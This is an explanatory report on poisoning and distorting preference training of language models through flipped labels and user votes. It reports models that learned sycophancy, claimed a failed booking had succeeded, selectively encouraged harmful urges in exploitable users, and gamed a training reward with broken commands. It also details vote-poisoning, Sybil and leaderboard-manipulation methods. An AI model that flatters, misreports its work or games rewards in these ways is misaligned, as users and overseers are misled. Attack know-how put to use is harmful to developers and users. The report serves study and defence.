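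The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. Each feature list, treated as a vector, has length at most 1, so one flip can shift the total push by at most 2β. If the honest data pushes away from the attacker's target with total strength G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. Varied comparisons can also rule out an attack that would be possible with repetitive ones, because 100 flips have 100 times the effect of one when their shifts all point the same way, but only ten times the effect when the shifts are all at right angles to each other.

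G is a sum over the honest comparisons, so doubling a dataset with more comparisons of the same kind roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. Similarly, Nika and colleagues (2025) concluded that the number of records an attacker must inject to force a chosen policy on the learner grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

These bounds are consistent with the 250-document result. They apply to an attacker who wants a particular overall policy, which honest labels counteract throughout the dataset. Honest data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to remove the backdoor.

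The team tested the selection methods on small problems. In one, the team chose seven of 50 comparisons to flip and computed the effect, and both methods recovered those seven from the effect alone. Another used 401 comparisons and ten flips. Because the team built each problem to have a solution, these tests don't show how many flips a realistic attack would take. A later experiment with the greedy method, described below, flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels.

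### Training that tolerates bad labels

Some researchers have tried to reduce the damage from bad labels by changing the training formula. Their methods rely on different assumptions about those labels, and these assumptions largely determine which attacks each method can withstand.

Noise-corrected DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of being wrong, independently of the others, and that ε is below one half. It replaces the ordinary loss ℓ(z) for a comparison, where z is the model's current lead for the recorded winner, with:

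[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

In effect, this correction subtracts the wrong votes expected from random error. In the earlier pair, with 80 honest votes for A and 20 for B, a 30% error rate would change the split to 62 to 38 on average. The correction turns 62 to 38 back into exactly 80 to 20.

An attacker can choose which votes to flip. Suppose there are two such pairs, and the attacker makes the same number of errors, 60 in 200 votes, but puts them all on the first pair. The first pair now has 20 votes for A and 80 for B, while the second still has 80 for A and 20 for B. The correction treats the first pair as if it had 125 votes for B and minus 25 for A, which strengthens the attacker's false majority. No finite reward gap fits a negative vote count, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. The correction also exaggerates the honest majority on the second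 pair, to 125 votes for A and minus 25 for B.

Corruption-robust RLHF, which Mandal and colleagues studied in 2024, makes the weaker assumption that an attacker can corrupt any comparisons they choose, up to a given fraction of the dataset.

Yang, Xu and Lai (October 2026) followed their label-flip attack with a defence for DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels and that the developer knows K. Its method, Trim-K, calculates how far flipping each comparison's label could move training, then deletes the K comparisons with the largest values, without trying to identify which labels were flipped. For a log-linear model, this value is β times the length of v. Flipping a label reverses v without changing its length, so the attacker can't use flips to protect a comparison from deletion. A softer version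 keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

For log-linear models that stay within a bounded distance of their starting point, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K label flips can move the result, even if the attacker knows about the defence. One part of the limit accounts for the flips that survive trimming, and the other for the honest information that trimming removes. The limit does not guarantee that trimming will do better than plain DPO.

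The test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, and each attack flipped 30% of the labels. The model was a simple one with 384 features, not a full language model. The table gives the distance between each trained model and the one that plain DPO would have produced from clean labels, so lower is better.

| Training method | What it assumes about bad labels | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effect | Flips aimed at a target model |
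|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | None | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | Random, at a known rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | At most K, chosen in any way | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty for moving from the starting model | At most K, chosen in any way | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Noise correction was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones, as the example with two pairs suggests. Fu and colleagues had already found that it lowered their measure of attack success for a backdoor in Llama 2 7B only from 30.0 to 28.6.

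Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that the method deletes. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped labels. About 25% of the remaining labels were still flipped, and Trim-K had also deleted nearly 28,000 honest comparisons. The team had chosen the flips to mislead plain DPO, without adapting them to Trim-K.

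Adding the penalty helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, which gave a distance of 0.130 without any trimming. Such a penalty also limits what the model can learn from honest labels. With no attack, it left the model 0.069 from the clean result, farther than plain DPO moved when 30% of the labels were flipped at random.

Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. In their experiments with smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the flips. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards honest data unnecessarily. To choose K, a developer has to estimate how many labels a single attacker could have supplied, which depends on how many accounts that attacker controls.

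## Why user feedback is not ground truth

Honest raters may not prefer the safe answer by the four-to-one margin assumed in the file-permissions example, because a programmer who doesn't notice a missing permission check has good reason to press thumbs-up.

### Four things a thumbs-up might report

A thumbs-up might mean that the answer was true, that it was useful, that it pleased the user, or that the user would still approve of it after seeing how things turned out. Often all four are true at once, so it is easy to treat a vote as evidence of any of them.

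Suppose a programmer asks the coding assistant whether a new file-sharing feature with no permission check is ready for release. The assistant could praise the code and call it ready, or it could point out that any user can open any other user's files and that fixing this will delay the release by a week.

| What the vote might report | Flattering wrong answer | Unwelcome right answer |
|---|---|---|
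| It was true | No | Yes |
| It was useful | No | Yes |
| It pleased the user | Yes | No |
| The user would approve later | Only if nobody finds the hole | Probably |

When the programmer votes, only the third row is certain. The fourth row is closer to what the developer wants, but it isn't the same as truth, because a user who never discovers a mistake may keep approving it for years.

Real votes show signs of both problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their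 values, often expressing regret, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. The study can't show that the risky content itself caused the approval, because the votes covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

*RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given in hindsight, after a simulation of the consequences. Ordinary training produced higher immediate satisfaction but lower hindsight ratings, less real benefit and more regret.

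### Who bothers to rate

Most users never rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They pressed a thumbs button on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations.

Users who rate conversations are unlikely to be a random sample. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for practical tasks and found that scores clustered around 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly rate after a very good or very bad experience. More of the scores were good than bad, but comments that users type into the chat are more often negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was common in later turns and positive feedback was rare. *The Era of Real-World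 Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often leave without commenting.

A simple formula gives the size of the distortion. If satisfied users vote at rate s and dissatisfied users at rate d, then:

observed odds of approval = true odds × (s/d)

Suppose an answer satisfies 9,000 of 10,000 users, but only 0.5% of the satisfied users vote, compared with 5% of the other 1,000. The developer receives 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, so the answer appears to have satisfied 47% of users instead of 90%. Ten times as many users would produce ten times as many votes, but the share of thumbs-up would still be 47%.

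A developer who only compares two versions of a model could ignore this distortion if it stayed constant, but it may not. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback. The approval rate can then change because different users are voting or because they are voting on different kinds of conversation.

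### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of honest votes contributing to a bad model is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added users' votes as another signal.

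OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but two points lower on the votes. If the votes carry 10% of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). If they carry 40%, it loses by 0.2, even though its scores on both signals are the same as before.

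OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report the effect of the votes separately from that of the other changes. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Before release, the updated model went through three kinds of check that bear on sycophancy:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
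- A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, seemed to show that they liked it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The A/B tests were not independent of the training, because both relied partly on users' votes. OpenAI judges the tests by thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, the votes would have made it look better.

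The update's test results were positive, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

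OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

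Neither statement included a promise to stop training on votes. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction moves the target from the third row of the table to the fourth. This should reduce flattery that users later regret, but it would do less about false beliefs that they continue to hold.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this process could go much further. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users played by another language model. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in most test situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

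Users can't penalise a false claim that they cannot detect. In one situation, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to mark the assistant down when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another experiment, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. As with rarely rated subjects, votes from the other 98% did little to prevent this. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that forms without an attacker.

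Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which would be harder to notice.

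The model could identify these users from their descriptions. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't do this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

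The original model cleared 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Training without validation-seekers left that figure unchanged, and each ten-percentage-point increase in their share of users raised it by three to four points. The trained model still distinguished blameless posters from blameworthy ones about as well as before, but it was more likely to clear both. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The clearance rate rose by 11 points among blamed posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request. When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the model instead targeted the validation-seekers, as in the earlier study, and cleared at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

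In both studies, standard sycophancy tests mostly missed the change. However, neither study used real users, and Zhang and colleagues measured fault by popular vote. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were much more sycophantic than real ones, which suggests that such experiments could exaggerate the danger. But it also found that real users and models made each other more sycophantic as a conversation went on, while models drew back from sycophantic simulated users, so simulation could also understate the danger. Williams and colleagues' argument requires only that a small minority of real users vote like their simulated users, which they don't claim are typical.

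### Raters who contradict themselves

Paid annotators have less reason than users to reward flattery, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of their ratings don't express a preference at all, because people will answer a question on which they have no opinion. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and in 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

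One PRISM annotator saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to say what the correct score would be, and a reward model trained on those ratings learns nothing about what the person values. Other contradictions involved real considerations. Another annotator rated the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

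Averaging removes most random errors, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that these errors leaned in one direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half, and excluding the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Being more consistent doesn't make the first group right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the gap. A later section discusses how to distinguish unreliable raters from people who disagree with the majority.

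Asking people to explain their choices may not catch careless ones, because people can justify a choice they didn't make. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice with the alternative. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained ten of their choices. For four of the ten, the screen presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the participant's explanation didn't mention the switch, and some participants praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

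The figure means that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the person intended the recorded label. It probably overstates how many people were fooled, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps and paid workers may not bother to report an apparent glitch. It also doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary.

Wu also measured how easy it is to detect bad labels after a reward model has trained on them. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy (the share of test pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher) by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy doesn't reflect the smaller gap because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the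 clearest 30%, and honest raters are presumably least reliable on close pairs.

### What a rating is evidence of

Feedback is still useful. Users try things that no test designer thought of, and they know whether the code ran in their own project. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its offline tests missed the GPT-4o problem, which it recognised over two days of watching signals that included users' reactions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

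Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, which captured users' reactions without asking for votes. The model identified a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs buttons did. Human readers agreed with 85% of the negative labels in a sample. The team recommends the method mainly for finding conversations that deserve a closer look, and warns that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. An engineer who reads the conversation can notice that the user was mistaken, but a reward signal built directly from the user's reaction passes the mistake on to the model.

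How much a vote reveals about correctness depends on how differently users treat right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by:

P(thumbs-up | correct) / P(thumbs-up | wrong)

Suppose 60% of voters approve of code that works and 10% approve of code that crashes. The ratio of these approval rates is 6, so a thumbs-up is good evidence that the code runs. If 60% approve whether or not the code checks permissions, the ratio is 1 and votes carry no information about security, however many there are. The ratio could be below 1 among users who are keen to release a feature, like the programmer with the file-sharing feature. If 70% of them approve of false reassurance and 50% approve of an accurate warning, each thumbs-up makes it less likely that the answer was correct.

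The ratio therefore varies by type of question, and the developer can't estimate it from the votes alone. The developer also needs a sample of rated answers that someone has checked for correctness without seeing the ratings.

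## Poisoning through ordinary prompts and votes

A dishonest user, like an honest one, can only submit prompts and votes. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed language models, lists "feedback poisoning" through the rating option as a separate threat.

Hillel and colleagues tested how much such a user can influence a model. They note that developers have had reasons to treat votes as low-risk: honest votes should dilute dishonest ones, preference training seems to change tone more than knowledge, and users can't choose the model's words.

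Their attack gets around the last of these obstacles. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants and sometimes an ordinary one, then upvotes the first and downvotes the second. If the developer trains on those votes, the next version should lean towards the wanted answer. The attacker hopes it will do so even when other people ask a plain question.

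### Why the answer must be possible but not certain

Most of the experiments used KTO. For a single rated answer, the quantity that training tries to reduce is:

loss = 1 − σ(f β (d − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, d = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) is the rise in the answer's log-probability since training began, and z is the baseline, the model's average drift. After a thumbs-up, training reduces the loss by raising d.

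A model never writes an impossible answer, so the attacker never gets to vote on one. At the other extreme, an answer with a probability of 99% has almost no room to rise. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the wanted one with probability p. A thumbs-up then pushes the log-odds of the wanted answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The attacker can cast that vote on a fraction p of attempts, so the average push per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p):

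| Chance of the wanted answer | Push from one thumbs-up | Average push per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Voting down the ordinary answers doubles the averages but leaves the pattern unchanged. A rarer answer requires more prompts from the attacker, but not more votes. If the model gives the answer 1% of the time, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to get one answer worth rewarding, and a developer might notice an account that sends 100 similar prompts and rates one reply.

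The advantage of an even split comes from p. Hillel and colleagues explain the attack's strength slightly differently, attributing it to the use of prompts for which the starting reward is near zero. But the model and its reference copy are identical when training begins, so d is zero for every answer to every prompt.

The team tested whether models would follow the prompt by measuring how often they gave the wanted answer when it called for an even split. Qwen2.5-7B did so 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B, another small open model, 68%, often with extra text around the answer. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. The team did not train GPT-5, so its result shows only that a user could get a much stronger model to supply the material for an attack.

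### Why the lesson can carry over

The votes concern an artificial prompt that no honest user would write. Training on them could teach the model a response specific to prompts of that form. But the same weights also produce its answers to ordinary questions, and the more a question resembles the artificial prompt, the more of the change should carry over to it.

In one comparison that supports this, the attack worked better when the artificial prompt also contained the question that ordinary users would ask. Hillel and colleagues suggest that repeated votes then tie the answer the attacker wants to the question itself. But they had no direct evidence of what the model had learned, and the results depended heavily on how they asked.

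### What the experiments found

The standard training set had 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The rest came from a general-purpose public preference dataset. The team used Zephyr-7B for the main results and cross-checked them on Qwen2.5-7B. A script built the poisoned records by pairing prompts with prepared answers and votes, so the experiments simulated the attacker's sessions with the model.

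In forced-choice tests, the model had to pick between a healthy statement and a poisoned one. In open-question tests, it wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the poison had affected the answer. The table gives the results for the stronger version of the attack on the invented animal, with the standard training set.

| What the attacker wanted | Training method | Forced choice | Open answers |
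|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | KTO | 65%, up from 5% | No effect |
| Belief in false financial news | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Belief in an invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

Without the ordinary question in the prompt, the model chose the invented animal 51% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so this version of the attack mostly stopped the model from rejecting the false claim. For comparison, the team also inserted question-and-answer records directly, as an attacker with access to the training data could. The model then chose the falsehoods 97% of the time and repeated them in 93% of open answers. Preference training can therefore plant a new claim, but a user with only prompts and votes was much less successful.

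The attacks had little effect on general test scores. Before training, the model scored 63.2% on TinyMMLU, a short exam that covers many subjects. It stayed at around 60% after the attack with the invented animal, and its score rose by two points after the attack with false news.

Diluting the poisoned ratings gave little protection in the forced-choice test. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for poisoned documents. They suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most clean ratings push it in unrelated ones. The attack again exploits a rarely rated subject, since few of the clean ratings can have concerned the financial claims in question.

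### Why open answers were harder to change

People usually ask a chatbot open questions, so the last column of the table matters more than the one before it. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers in every training set of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned, so as many as 2,000 poisoned ratings had no effect. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough votes would close the gap, but an attacker who supplies half of all ratings is no longer an ordinary user.

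Insecure code was the exception. The attacker wanted programs that don't verify that they have connected to the genuine server, and after the standard attack, 60% of open answers contained such code. The team doesn't report how often the original model wrote it on the same open tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The team's explanation for the difference is that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to make it assert something new.

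Going from 5% to 65% in the forced choice multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 35. If the attack multiplied the odds by the same factor in open answers, a claim that the model would otherwise make once in 10,000 answers would appear in only about 0.35% of them, while a coding habit that started at 4% would reach about 60%. These starting rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the attack's effect could depend on how common the behaviour already was.

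Two features of the experiments may also have made forced choices look easier to change. The poisoned prompts set out both possible answers, much as the forced-choice test did, so that test resembled the training more than an open question did. For open answers, the team also used a learning rate five times lower and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing. A developer who used those settings might see smaller effects in forced choices too.

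The DPO results are weak. On the forced-choice task, the 11% for DPO is far below the 51% or 65% for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. The 5% for DPO in open answers is also small, although KTO had no effect there with the same amount of poison. The experiment still suggests that the vulnerability isn't limited to KTO.

The attacker in the coding example also had 100 ratings among 10,000 honest ones. The forced-choice result shows that this can be enough to change what a model selects, and the insecure-code result shows that votes can affect the code it writes. But the code experiment used twice as many poisoned ratings and only 1,800 clean ones. The study did not test open coding answers at the example's ratio, or with 60 honest votes on the same subject opposing the attacker's.

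### What developers disclose

Several companies reserve the right to train on ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if people who have opted out of training press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the whole conversation. It excludes business customers' data by default, but they can choose to share it.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes similar terms for users of its consumer products. When a user votes on a response, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it in training. The same terms apply to votes from business customers, although Anthropic doesn't train on their other conversations by default. An organisation can turn off the voting buttons for its members.

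Coding products also collect less deliberate signals. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced new terms for individual accounts, effective 24 April 2026, with a setting to opt out. GitHub may use data from its assistant Copilot, including thumbs ratings and the suggestions that a user accepted or modified. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that the company had already tried this with data from Microsoft employees and seen higher acceptance rates.

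These policies cover what a company may do with a vote, but not whether the vote becomes a reward, helps engineers choose conversations to study, or goes unused. A few technical accounts are more specific. Besides OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the clearest come from Meta and Cursor.

### Votes at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment with users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can mark a reply with a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million replies, 10% of which had one. They then combined the model's score with helpfulness and safety scores based on paid annotators' labels.

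The votes changed the chatbot's behaviour on live traffic. Users left 9.7% more hearts for a version trained with a small weight on the heart score than for one trained without it, and 28% more when the weight was larger. The chatbot became more cheerful and, at the larger weight, sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, although such replies had been only twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

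Nobody had attacked the system, but if a twofold difference in votes is enough to spread a habit, an attacker might try to create that difference on a narrow subject. If honest users leave hearts on 0.1% of replies, 100,000 replies about that subject would get about 100 hearts, and an attacker could double the rate by adding another 100.

This attacker would face obstacles that Hillel and colleagues' attacker didn't. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting a reward model may not be enough to change the language model. The helpfulness and safety scores could also outweigh the heart score. Han and colleagues found that their heart model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers and considered it useful mainly for tone, so a false claim would have to score well enough on helpfulness.

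Han and colleagues did little to protect the data itself. They describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they did no major filtering of the reward model's training data and kept the adversarial examples. They had tried removing data that penalised proper refusals, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the safety score instead. That score might not catch a missing permission check or a false report about a company.

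### Live training at Cursor

Cursor's Tab model learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The model should therefore show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted.

Suppose honest programmers accept an insecure suggestion 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.05, so training discourages it. If 10% of the showings go to attackers who always accept it, the acceptance rate rises to 28% and the average reward becomes 0.03, so training encourages it. The reward becomes positive when the attackers' share passes about 6%. Reaching that share would take an enormous number of accounts or requests on a common task, but it might take very few on a rarely used software library.

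As with KTO, the attacker can do little about a suggestion that the model never makes or always makes.

Cursor can update its Composer model every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal from users as noisy and needing large batches, with each cycle drawing on billions of tokens of use. A few dishonest reactions could easily be lost in that noise, but Composer still responded to consistent incentives. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the engineers had been discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected both problems.

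Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job are unforgiving. Their argument holds for failures users can see, but not for a security hole that honest programmers miss and an attacker approves.

Frequent retraining could also let an attack build on itself. Once a round of votes makes the model give the attacker's preferred answer to ordinary prompts more often, the attacker has more chances to reward it. Honest users could reverse the change by voting against the answer, or strengthen it by voting for the answer if it seems to work. Hillel and colleagues trained their models on a fixed set of ratings, so they didn't test either possibility.

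*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) offers indirect evidence from small models retrained every night on attempts that simulated shoppers seemed to approve of. There was no attacker, but one version of the system counted polite thanks as success even when the attempt had failed. Three of its five test runs collapsed after the model trained on those failed attempts on the first night. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights and learned from only 30 tasks a day, so a large product would be much less sensitive to a few bad examples.

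### The missing information about filters

Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial product, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. A filter could look for their artificial prompts, which already contained the answer the attacker wanted from the model. But several differently worded prompts worked about as well as one, and slightly better for open answers, so blocking a single phrase would not be enough.

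None of the companies says in these documents how it checks votes for manipulation. Anthropic does disclose that it removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but a filter that ran only after that step could not detect that 100 similar votes came from one account. A filter that ran earlier could count votes per account, though an attacker could respond by spreading votes over many accounts.

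## Sybil attacks: one attacker, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many accounts that the system counts as separate people. Each of these accounts is called a Sybil, a name taken from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. In the coding example, the attacker's twenty accounts with five ratings each are Sybils. Splitting the 100 ratings across accounts gets around rules that apply to each account separately, such as OpenAI's limit on prompts from each InstructGPT user. It doesn't give the ratings more influence on training, which treats a rating the same way whoever sent it.

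Other groups can produce the same pattern of votes without being Sybils. The members of an organised campaign are separate people with one account each, so even a perfect identity check would admit them all. They may also sincerely hold the opinion they are voting for, and the developer then has to decide whether to discount it. Paid raters would pass the check too, because they are real people, although whoever pays them decides how they vote. If they sell their logins instead, the accounts become Sybils because the buyer controls them.

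### Why a system can't be sure who is separate

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. These networks guard against a hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers, but this doesn't help if one attacker owns them all. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pass as several, except under conditions he considered unrealistic for a large system.

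His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and attackers can't break standard cryptography. But a computer knows the others only through their messages, so it must either test a newcomer itself or rely on other members to vouch for the newcomer.

A test has to demand something that one participant could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. It also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as ρ participants, rounded down, so a server 1,000 times as fast as the slowest phone can pass as 1,000 users. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass under any number of names, one after another.

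Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for them, an attacker who has gained q identities can admit any number of others.

Preventing a Sybil attack without a central authority would therefore require participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. The result rules out a general guarantee, but partial defences can still help, since a puzzle limits how many identities an attacker can create.

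An AI company that issues accounts is a kind of central authority, but it usually doesn't know who is behind each account. If it asks for an email address or phone number, it relies on the email provider or phone company to limit how many a person can have. Douceur warned that protection that depends on someone else's system can disappear when they change that system. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have weakened a storage network that used those addresses to tell computers apart.

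*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Sybils also weaken defences that tolerate a certain share of bad participants. If a training method can tolerate 10% dishonest accounts and each attacker runs twenty, it can tolerate only about 0.5% dishonest people.

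### Moving a model up Chatbot Arena

The most detailed measurements of vote manipulation in AI come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site gives each model a Bradley-Terry rating, using the same formula that reward models apply to answers. The votes are preference data from strangers, although they affect a ranking rather than a model's weights, and the site has published many of them.

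Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers to simulate an attack on a copy of its data. The attacker first has to identify the anonymous models. Many models will give their names if asked, but the site discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name. With the best prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could still tell most target models from the rest with over 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for the target whenever it seems to be present and otherwise abstains.

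The copy held 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. The attacker had to submit 206,000 prompts to cast them, because a random pair drawn from 129 models includes any given model only about once in 65 attempts. Low-ranked models had fewer honest votes and were easier to move. Llama 13B rose from 129th to 125th with 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

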